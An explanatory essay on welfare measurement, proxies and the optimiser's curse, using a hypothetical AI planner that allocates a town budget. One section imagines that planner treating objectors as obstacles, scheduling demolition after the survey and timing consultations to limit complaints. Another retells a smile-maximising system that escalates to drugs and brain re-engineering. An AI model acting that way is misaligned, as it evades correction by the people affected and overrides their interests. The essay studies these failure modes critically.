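# Epistemic humility and the risk of overconfident AI-driven optimisation of human welfare

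## Welfare, measured objectives and epistemic humility

AI-driven optimisation of human welfare means using an AI system to find the actions that will, by some measure, make people's lives go best. The measure might be a survey of life satisfaction, a record of what people choose, or a model trained on human judgements, but it is always an estimate of what is good for people. A system that plans as though the estimate were exact can pick outcomes that those people would reject, and can override the people who could have pointed out the error. Epistemic humility, by contrast, means holding beliefs no more firmly than the evidence warrants and acting in ways that let others find and fix mistakes.

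Researchers now propose such systems. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked the companies behind large language models to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing instead of their approval of the next reply. Its training would reward outcomes such as reduced regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, and the user could always overrule it. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes members of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out a broader programme for AI that helps people flourish. They also warned that a framework which treats the human good as settled "will quickly become oppressive", because individuals misjudge what will make them better off, cultures revise their values, and the science of wellbeing is unfinished.

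### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value, since giving to charity may be a good thing to do without being good for the giver. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) also distinguishes it from instrumental goods such as wealth, which help a person only by leading to something else. Philosophers disagree about what is good for a person in itself, and their answers fall into three groups.

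Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its length and intensity, which implies that an oyster with a faint flicker of pleasure, if it lived long enough, would have a better life than a fulfilled human being who died at eighty. John Stuart Mill avoided this conclusion by arguing that some pleasures are higher in quality, and that no amount of the lower kind outweighs them. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a harder case for hedonists. It would give its user any experiences they liked while hiding that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not only to feel as if they are doing them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition itself leads to more pleasure, since people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it. Still, a planner that accepted hedonism would have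 no objection in principle to the machine.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Economists took up the idea partly because choices are observable and pleasure is hard to measure. On the simplest version, satisfying any current desire makes someone better off, even a furious teenager's desire to shoot himself. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime has the implausible result that people could be better off addicted to Derek Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning that the addict can always meet. Some theorists therefore appeal to what a person would want if fully informed, which no record of choices contains. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a planner who gives people something they would want if informed, but do not want now, satisfies no actual desire, so a desire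 theorist should not count it as a benefit.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people, and that neither pleasure nor desire explains why. Perfectionists, a subgroup, say these goods develop human nature. Critics find the approach élitist because it implies that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Another is to put autonomy, the running of one's own life, on the list. But even an élitist theory of welfare does not justify imposing it on anyone, because someone can think they know exactly what is good for their neighbour and also think that paternalism, interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good, is always wrong.

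### Objectives, proxies and optimisation

A computer cannot maximise friendship or flourishing directly. It needs an objective, a quantity that its designers build or train it to maximise. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes the objective function as a method for calculating one number that expresses how desirable a possible solution is, and optimisation as the search for the solution with the highest number. A number that stands in for something nobody can measure directly is a proxy.

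Stray reconstructed a real case at Facebook from public documents. In January 2018 the company's chief executive changed the goal of its product teams from showing relevant content to producing "meaningful social interactions", reasoning that stronger relationships improve wellbeing. Facebook surveyed a panel of thousands of users about which content they had found meaningful. A model then predicted which posts would lead a given user into such an interaction, and the news feed moved those posts up. The software therefore maximised a prediction of a survey answer about interactions that earlier research had found to correlate with wellbeing. Facebook accepted a drop in use, estimating that related changes to video cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. It gave no public account of whether meaningful interactions had increased, and its systems could not observe any effect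 on users' lives.

Researchers who try to align AI with human values have also mostly chosen a proxy, often without saying what it is a proxy for. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers in the field. They found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used some form of utility maximisation and 79% never defined values. The last figure is less reliable than the others because the annotators agreed on that question only about three-quarters of the time. A paper that maximises preferences may be assuming a desire theory of welfare, or only that preferences are a decent guide to something else, and these assumptions fail in different circumstances.

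### A town council and its planner

Suppose a town council lets an AI planner allocate its community budget. Every spring the council asks residents how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. The planner has the past surveys, the council's records and a list of proposals with their costs: a debt-advice office, a later evening bus, visits to isolated pensioners, and a park on the site of the old covered market. It predicts how much each proposal will raise the average score per pound spent, ranks the proposals, and funds them in order until the money runs out.

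Economists have already recommended something similar to AI-driven optimisation of welfare, but without the AI. *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2022) calls it the social planner perspective, and quotes the economist Paul Frijters and co-authors, who advise governments to rank all possible policies by the extra happiness each generates per pound. The approach has real merits, because it counts everyone's welfare, imposes some discipline on public spending and can expose well-meant policies that fail. For example, many people believed that the "scared straight" programme kept delinquent teenagers out of crime until a randomised trial found that it made them more likely to offend.

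Frijters and co-authors would keep life satisfaction as their measure only until a better metric comes along, and would regularly update their list of what works. But researchers would make these corrections. The citizens' only role in this scheme, as Fabian and colleagues read it, seems to be electing the government. These critics object that the planner claims expertise on how citizens' lives are going, when citizens have plenty of expertise on that themselves.

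### Three uncertainties

The planner can be wrong about the park in three quite different ways.

It can be wrong about what effect the park will have. Perhaps a park raised scores in a similar town because that town had no other green space. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, in *Wellbeing policy needs theory*, argue that research in this area concentrates on estimating effects and lacks a theory of why, where and when they hold. This is the easiest of the three errors to deal with, since the council can build the park and look at the next survey.

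It can be wrong about how well the score tracks welfare. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that similar answers to a questionnaire can conceal real differences between groups in what they experience and value. Fabian and colleagues report a stark instance from their work with people in financial hardship: one woman said she had once thought her domestic abuse was normal, and so nothing to be dissatisfied about. A larger sample would not have caught this, because each new survey would have repeated the error. (Survey scales have other weaknesses, which need a fuller treatment.)

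It can also be wrong about which account of welfare is right. Suppose the park would give mild pleasure to many people, while the market holds most of the friendships of a few hundred regulars. A hedonist and an objective list theorist could agree on every fact and still disagree about which option leaves the town better off. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning algorithm that makes a similar separation between uncertainty about outcomes and moral uncertainty, the conflict between moral theories. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further and argues that the worth of some futures may emerge only as people live through them, in which case no forecast could determine that worth.

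The separation matters because the confidence a planner reports usually covers only the first kind. Suppose the planner is 90% confident that the park will raise the average score. Suppose also that a careful outsider sees an 80% chance that a higher score here reflects better lives, on the planner's account of welfare, and a 70% chance that this account is right. If the three claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about one half. The numbers are invented, and the park might do some good even if one claim were false. But most councils would act rather differently on an even chance than on 90% confidence.

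### Epistemic humility as two demands

An epistemically humble planner should have calibrated beliefs, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% chance turn out true. It should also act in ways that leave room for correction, so that the people affected can discover a mistake, object to it and get it reversed.

Philosophers disagree about whether humility requires more than the first demand. Church and Barrett, in *Intellectual Humility*, define the virtue as accurately tracking the standing of one's own beliefs, which is close to calibration. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, think this accuracy is not enough. They describe a man who knows that his opinions on current affairs are unjustified, yet still makes proclamations about politics and turns hostile when questioned. On their view, a humble person also owns their limitations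 by admitting them, caring about them and responding to them without hostility. It is unclear what regret or care would amount to in a planner. The behaviour they describe carries over more easily, such as deferring to others, looking for more information and considering counter-evidence fairly.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws a similar distinction in classifying chatbot replies, with one category for acknowledging uncertainty ("I can't know for certain") and another for leaving the decision with the user. A reply can do the first without the second. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) also separates humility from accuracy, pointing out that a system can be right and still fail at humility by overstating its certainty, or be wrong and still show humility by flagging its output as unverified.

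The town planner can meet the first demand and still fail the second. Suppose it accounts for all three uncertainties and correctly concludes that the park has an even chance of leaving residents better off. They gain 10 units of welfare if the park succeeds and lose 4 if it fails. The expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the planner has the market demolished. A second planner with identical beliefs closes the market for one summer, lays turf and benches on the site, asks residents what they think, and goes ahead only if the response is good. If the trial reduces welfare by 1 unit and reveals whether the park would succeed, the expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The first planner's beliefs were sound, but it never looked for a plan that would let anyone stop it.

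The second demand is more than good arithmetic. A competent planner would sometimes run the trial anyway, but if the trial meant losing more than 2 units, the same calculation would favour demolition, and that calculation is only as good as the estimates that go into it. A planner that accepts correction only when its own calculation favours doing so gives no protection against errors in that calculation. Leaving room for correction does have a downside for residents who would have enjoyed the park a year earlier. Humility is also compatible with action, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) recommends that practitioners go on predicting and building while openly stating the conditions behind their judgements.

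### Objections as obstacles

Suppose traders and shoppers had collected two thousand signatures against the park before the demolition. A planner whose goal is the survey score would use the petition only to forecast that some respondents will give lower scores next spring, and that councillors may hold up a programme with a good predicted return. Both would reduce the score it expects, so it would look for ways to limit them. It might schedule the demolition for the week after the survey closes, or hold the consultation in December, when traders are busiest. The central worry about overconfident optimisation is that the planner treats objectors as obstacles to a higher score.

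They might instead be evidence that the score is missing something, or that the planner's account of welfare is wrong. A planner that is certain the score and welfare rise together cannot use them that way, because under the ordinary rules of probability a belief that starts at 100% stays there whatever evidence comes in. Human experts can get into the same position. Fabian and colleagues cite psychologists who inferred from survey data that cigarette taxes can make smokers happier, and complain that nobody suggested asking the smokers, whose opinions the social planner would put down to cognitive bias. (Whether residents' consent matters apart from what it reveals about their welfare is another question.)

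None of this requires the town planner to intend harm or forecast badly. The best-known illustrations are fables, such as King Midas and Eliezer Yudkowsky's imagined system that optimises for human smiles. *Desired behaviors* retells the second, in which the system starts with benevolent methods, moves on to drugs when they prove more efficient, and ends by re-engineering brains. The fables are weak evidence about real systems, but the planner's problem doesn't depend on such extreme behaviour. Greater skill would make the problem worse in one respect, because a planner that predicts people well can also predict which timetable will produce the fewest complaints. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once it becomes the target, adds to the problem. The harder the planner searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find plans that raise the score without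 improving anyone's life.

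## What measures of welfare record and what they miss

The town council's planner ranks proposals by one number, the average answer to a question about life satisfaction. Governments use several other measures for this purpose, and a planner given a different one might well keep the market. Anything a measure leaves out has no effect on the ranking, however much residents care about it.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

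Since 2011 Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, explains that analysts look for statistical relationships between people's answers and their circumstances, such as unemployment or access to green space. Nobody asks people what a new park has done for their satisfaction. The results therefore rest on what people have lived through rather than on their predictions.

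The Treasury adds up the gains in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change on the life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. A scheme that raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years is therefore valued at 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per participant in each of those years.

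Suppose the council can afford only one of two proposals. The later bus would raise the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by an average of 0.2 points for a year, and the debt-advice office would raise it by 5 points for each of 40 people for a year. Each proposal would produce 200 WELLBYs (1,000 × 0.2 for the bus and 40 × 5 for the office), valued at £2.6 million, so if they cost the same, the planner has no reason to prefer either.

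This equality hides where people started. The 40 debtors might go from 2 to 7, while the bus passengers were mostly at 7 already. The Treasury does allow analysts to give extra weight to gains for poorer households, but the weight depends on income: a group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2 to the power 1.3, or about 2.5. In the guidance's worked example of a youth programme, the analysts multiply the participants' extra income by 2.4 and leave their WELLBYs as they are. A point gained by someone at 2 therefore counts exactly as much as a point gained by someone at 8. (Moral theories disagree about whether it should.)

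The average also doesn't show how many people gained or lost. People answer in whole numbers, so no passenger can go from 7 to 7.2. A total of 200 WELLBYs could mean that 200 passengers went up by a point and 800 stayed the same, or that 600 went up by a point and 400, who live on the new route and now hear buses at midnight, went down by one.

HM Treasury warns that life satisfaction is unlikely to pick up a small improvement in road safety, and that it does not easily capture the value people place on something they never use, such as an old market they like to know is there. It also provides no evidence about a change that nobody has yet experienced. The national survey leaves out people in care homes and prisons. The council's own average would rise if the unhappiest traders left town after the demolition.

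People get used to many changes over time, although the guidance cites evidence that they adapt poorly to noise and unemployment. When a score recovers, the planner cannot tell whether the person's life improved or they came to expect less from it.

### Whether the points can be added

The sum for the bus and the debt office needs two assumptions, both of which HM Treasury states. The first is that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and the second is that a one-point change means the same for everybody. Neither follows from respondents' answers, which show only that a person who says 7 is reporting more satisfaction than if they had said 6.

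*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) starts from the point that answers on a happiness scale can be put in order, but the distances between them are unknown. Suppose two residents would both answer 5 under one plan, for an average of 5. Under a second plan, one would answer 2 and the other 7, for an average of 4.5, so the first plan scores higher. Squaring every score keeps the answers in the same order, but the first plan then averages 25 and the second averages (4 + 49) / 2 = 26.5. The second plan now scores higher, and the residents' answers don't show which set of labels is right.

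Many happiness surveys offer only a few categories, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people within one category can differ in how happy they are, as Bond told Purdue University (2019). Economists usually try to solve this problem with a statistical model that assumes happiness in each group follows a bell curve and estimates the average and spread of each curve. Bond and Lang prove that these estimates do not establish which group is happier on average unless the spreads are exactly equal.

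Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups. The first has an average of 1 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and the second has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Relabelling each happiness level x as e to the power x preserves the order of the levels, but each group's new average is e to the power (average + half the squared standard deviation). The exponent is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the first group and 0.8 + 0.72 = 1.52 for the second, so the second group is now ahead. Stretching the top of the scale enough will always put the group with the wider spread ahead, and stretching the bottom enough will put it behind.

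Their working paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, applied the argument to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage and disability on happiness and the claim that happiness follows a U-shape over a lifetime. All nine require some assumption about how happiness is distributed.

Other economists think these reversals are possible in principle but mostly implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, point out that relabelling can reverse a result only when the factor under study affects people differently at different levels of happiness. Even then, respondents would have to use the scale very unevenly, and the evidence reviewed in the paper suggests that people space their answers roughly evenly. In German survey data, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals impossible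 or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, timed people's answers, on the theory that people answer faster when their happiness is far from the boundary between two categories. The standard assumptions failed in some cases, but the timings mostly supported the usual conclusions.

These replies seem good enough to defend the claim that unemployment makes people unhappy. They give less support to the planner, which must compare the sizes of changes in welfare as well as their direction. Suppose each step below 5 is really worth one and a half times a step above it. Such mild unevenness would leave most published findings unchanged. But a debtor who goes from 2 to 7 now gains 3 × 1.5 + 2 = 6.5 units, so the debt office no longer ties with the bus, as it did when all steps counted equally, but scores 260 against 200 for a bus whose passengers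 were all above 5.

Bond and Lang prefer several indicators of welfare to one. Lang suggested to Medical Xpress (2019) that these could include suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage, and Bond admitted that the single summary score is "a really seductive thing". A single score is especially hard to give up when a machine has to rank options, because with several indicators somebody must decide what to do when they conflict.

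### QALYs and revealed preference

Health services mostly use an older unit, the quality-adjusted life year or QALY. One year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. In a common version, patients describe their health under five headings: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public, rather than the patients, provide the weight for each description. Researchers ask them, for example, how many years in full health they would value as much as ten years in the state described. If the answer is eight, the weight is 0.8. A treatment that improves a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years produces 0.2 × 10 = 2 QALYs.

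The QALY counts length of life directly, which the council's survey cannot do because it covers only living people. But the QALY leaves out most of what the council is deciding about. Visits to an isolated pensioner count as a QALY gain only if they change one of the pensioner's five answers, and none of the five headings is friendship. The QALY also leaves out the patient's own view of how bad their condition is if it differs from the public's. The QALY and the WELLBY are not fully independent, because HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* set the lower end of the WELLBY's price range to be as consistent as possible with the official value of a QALY.

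Economists who use revealed preference infer what something is worth to people from what they give up to get it. HM Treasury describes two such methods that would suit the park. One compares house prices in areas with more and less green space, and the other adds up the time and money visitors spend getting to a similar park. The Treasury trusts this kind of evidence more than surveys that ask people what they would pay, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

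House prices, however, record the preferences of people who can afford to bid. A pensioner who rents a room and walks to the market every day leaves almost no trace in them. The method also assumes that people know what they are choosing and predict its effects on them correctly. AI researchers have taken over a version of it, as Smart and colleagues observe: much work on alignment assumes that a system can learn people's values by watching their behaviour. (Training a chatbot on approval ratings is a related practice with problems of its own.)

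### Choosing against expected happiness

If people always chose whatever they expected to make them happiest, it would matter less whether a planner used choices or satisfaction scores. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose this way. Their 2,699 respondents came from three groups: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 Cornell students. One of the study's 13 hypothetical choices was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. To check whether people were just trying to look consistent, the researchers asked some respondents only one of the two questions.

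The two answers agreed 83% of the time, and expected happiness predicted choice far better than anything else the researchers measured. But most of the disagreements were in the same direction. Among the Denver patients who compared the two jobs, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while only 1% did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. The gap was widest when students chose between following their interests and a more practical career. 35% expected their interests to make them happier but chose the career, while 3% did the reverse. As a control, the researchers offered a choice between an apple and an orange, where happiness should be the only consideration, and only 5% of answers disagreed.

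Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain people's choices even after accounting for expected happiness. These people may have been making a mistake, or they may have wanted something besides their own happiness. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes how the team came to take the second possibility seriously. The data can't settle the question. The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents were forecasting their happiness, not reporting it. A planner must still decide how to treat the student who picks the practical career. If it maximises happiness, it will steer the student away from that career, and if it maximises satisfied preferences, it will help the student get there.

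The gap may also affect the price of a WELLBY. In all seven choices that set money against something else, people gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suspect that valuing things by their effect on happiness, relative to the effect of income, gives higher figures than people's willingness to pay. One case in HM Treasury's guidance fits that pattern. A study for Anglian Water valued sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property using WELLBYs, while customers' stated willingness to pay was £101,500. The guidance gives another explanation, which could also be true: the first figure came from people whose homes had flooded, and the second from people imagining a lower risk of flooding.

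### Experiments on the experience machine

Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives people a convincing simulated life. Someone inside it who wrongly believes they are loved would presumably report the same satisfaction as someone who is loved. If actually being loved makes a life go better, a survey of the two people would miss the difference.

Most people seem to think it matters whether their experiences are real. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students (84%) given Nozick's original scenario preferred reality to the machine. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that it might malfunction, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

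Felipe De Brigard suspected a different distortion, status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 he reversed the scenario, asking participants to imagine that their life so far had been a simulation and to say whether they wanted to leave. 87% chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% chose to stay even when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as the original responses suggest, far more should have chosen the millionaire's life. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) again explains people's reluctance to plug in by factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion.

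The samples were small, though, with only 24 people in the prison version. Another philosopher, Basil Smith, objected that leaving the simulation would mean losing everyone the participant knew, and wanting to keep one's friends is not a bias. De Brigard's design also replaces one status quo with another, because the machine is now the familiar option.

Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. Participants advised a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. This time 54.5% recommended the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris's machine life was also much more enjoyable, so people could value reality but think the extra pleasure outweighed it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people recruited online chose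 the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rowland's study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. This seems too harsh, since Rowland asked all 73 participants to explain their choice and only one said that it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality sacrifices no happiness when the two lives are equally happy, so even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case reality matters too. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but almost no evidence of how much.

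The other studies don't supply a figure either. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill in *Nozick's experience machine*, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, although a pill that changes how someone feels without hiding the world from them is arguably a different offer. Answers that change this much with the wording are a poor basis for a number in a planner's objective. But leaving reality out of the objective gives it a weight of zero, the one value most participants appear to reject.

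### A health algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a proxy that hospitals were already using to decide who got help. Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to score patients by risk. At the hospital they studied, the software automatically put patients in the top 3% forward for the programme and referred those in the top 45% to their doctor for consideration. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records.

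Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Around the cut-off for the top 3%, they had 26% more chronic illnesses. The developers had not used race as an input, and the software was good at its task of predicting how much each patient's care would cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers' explanations included obstacles to getting care, such as transport and time off work, as well as lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. Patients who had received less care in the past therefore appeared to need less in future.

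Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off for automatic admission. In a simulation that moved sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones until the gap closed, the Black share rose to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same patient data with different labels, the quantities that models learn to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own records of 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

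Cost was an understandable choice because insurers record it for every patient every year, while nobody records need. Anderson and colleagues describe the same temptation in training chatbots, where the outcomes that matter for wellbeing arrive late and are hard to observe, so developers use plentiful signals instead. The algorithm would have passed the usual test, which compares a model's predictions with what happened, because it predicted cost accurately. The researchers found the fault only when they checked its scores against a measure it had not been trained on.

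Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the software's owner, UnitedHealth, demanding that it show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2021 Obermeyer and colleagues published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict and what their software actually predicts, then check the difference for each group of patients. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age and similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That duty depends on a tool's inputs, but the fault found in 2019 was in the software's label. The improved label is also flawed, because a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people who rarely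 see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

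## How strong optimisation magnifies errors in the objective

The hospital software scored existing patients. The town council's planner also searches, comparing many possible plans and funding those with the highest scores. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the planner has overestimated it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is that overestimation contributed to the highest scores.

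### The optimiser's curse

This happens even when the council measures the right thing and the planner's estimates are correct on average. Suppose ten proposals would each raise the town's average life satisfaction by 0.1 points. The planner estimates each effect from survey data, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. It then funds the proposal with the highest estimate. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the planner predicts a gain of about 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 points, but residents gain only 0.1. If it compares 100 proposals, the highest estimate is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the predicted gain rises to about 0.35 while the actual gain stays at 0.1.

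This can happen even when the proposals aren't equally good. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the proposal that is really best. The best proposal's estimate is right on average, so the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the best proposal's true value. The proposal the planner picks can't be worth more than the best one, so its estimate is on average at least as high as its own true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which proposal wins.

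*The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the name to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in the simulation behind some of their figures, but still found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the proposals' true values get further apart. If one proposal is far better than the rest, it is chosen whatever the errors are, so its estimate is no more inflated than any other.

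With ten equally good proposals, the council is disappointed but loses nothing, because no other choice would have done better. It does lose when some proposals are better studied than others. Suppose earlier trials have shown that the debt-advice office would raise the average by 0.2 points, give or take about 0.02. The planner compares it with 20 untested ideas that would each raise the average by 0.1, and its errors about those have a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best-looking untested idea will seem to be worth about 0.29, and more than nine times in ten at least one of the 20 will look better than the debt-advice office. The council then gets half the benefit it could have had, because the planner's errors were largest for the proposals with the least evidence.

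### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The planner first works out what proposals of this kind are usually worth, which is its prior. It then pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean),

where k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors.

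Suppose past proposals were worth 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For an untested idea, k = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2, so an estimate of 0.29 becomes 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.138. For the debt office, k is about 0.86, and 0.2 becomes 0.186. The debt office is now ahead. (If every estimate were equally noisy, the correction would leave the ranking alone and only make the promise more modest.)

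On average, the proposal a planner ranks highest will be as good as its corrected estimate. Each corrected estimate is the average true value of all proposals with the same original estimate and the same amount of noise. Because this holds for each proposal separately, it also holds for whichever one ranks highest. But the planner must have the right prior and an accurate model of its own errors.

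It might get the prior wrong by learning from published studies, which tend to report the spectacular programmes. Suppose it concludes that true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 when the real figure is 0.05. Then k for an untested idea rises to 0.8, the estimate of 0.29 shrinks only to about 0.25, and the untested idea ranks above the debt office again.

The planner can also be wrong about the shape of its errors. Errors are heavy-tailed when very large ones are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose a clerk misplaces a decimal point and produces an estimate of 3 points for some idea, in a town where nothing has ever moved the average by more than 0.3. The formula turns this into 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.68, which is still the best score on the list by far. A sensible analyst would conclude that the estimate was almost certainly a mistake and return the idea to near 0.1. When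 errors are heavy-tailed, a more impressive estimate can be a reason for less confidence, and a formula that shrinks every estimate toward 0.1 by the same proportion cannot reflect this. Searching more widely makes the problem worse, because a long enough list will contain an error like the clerk's, and the planner will rank that idea first.

Some methods don't need a prior. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, estimate how much selection has inflated the winner's score and subtract that amount. In their test on an investment problem with 40 dimensions and 100 observations, scoring portfolios on the same data used to choose them overstated their performance. Splitting the data into five parts and testing each choice on the part left out understated it. The corrected score tracked true performance closely enough to find the best setting.

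All these methods estimate what the same measure would show on fresh data, so none of them can reveal a fault in the measure. If the life satisfaction survey misses what the market's regulars would lose, a prior built from past surveys misses it too.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who pointed out in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities rely on them for control. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* describes a common example from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared bubonic plague offered a reward for every dead rat, and some residents responded by breeding rats.

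David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) sorts the failures that come from optimising an imperfect measure into four kinds. One of these, regressional Goodhart, covers the optimiser's curse, in which a planner that selects for a high score also selects for errors that inflate the score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, greener towns may be happier, but if the greenest town in a planner's data is one-fifth parkland, the data provide little evidence that going far beyond that, such as by replacing the high street with grass, would make residents happier.

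In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. People on streets with tidy front gardens might report higher life satisfaction because they have secure homes, and sending council gardeners to other streets would not make anyone's home more secure.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with aims of their own. A bus company that knows how the council measures success can offer free rides during survey week. The rat breeders are another example.

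A remedy for one kind of Goodhart error may do nothing for another. Shrinkage helps with regressional Goodhart. A trial that sends gardeners to randomly chosen streets would expose causal Goodhart. More surveys from ordinary towns would make the planner more confident but wouldn't help with extremal Goodhart, because the errors occur in places those surveys don't cover.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

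A strong correlation between the planner's scores and welfare is much weaker reassurance for the council than it seems, because a single large error can determine which plan the planner picks. Suppose the planner can choose among 10,000 plans, and their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It scores 9,999 of them exactly right. The last plan is worth −5, which makes it the worst, but the planner scores it at +5. The correlation is still about 0.995. But the best of the other plans scores only about 3.9, so the planner picks the worst plan.

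An auditor who checked 100 plans at random would have a 1% chance of finding the error. The planner finds it every time because it looks for high scores. (A quantiliser, a planner that picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of plans, would choose the bad one only once in a hundred times.)

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a general bound on the loss from maximising a proxy. Roughly, the loss is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is small if the proxy gives at least one good option a fair score. The second is the proxy's largest overestimate of any option. Underestimates are therefore mostly harmless, since the planner needs only one good plan with a fair score, but a single large overestimate can lead it to choose a bad plan. The correlation between the proxy and true value is a poor guide to this risk because it averages over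 all the options.

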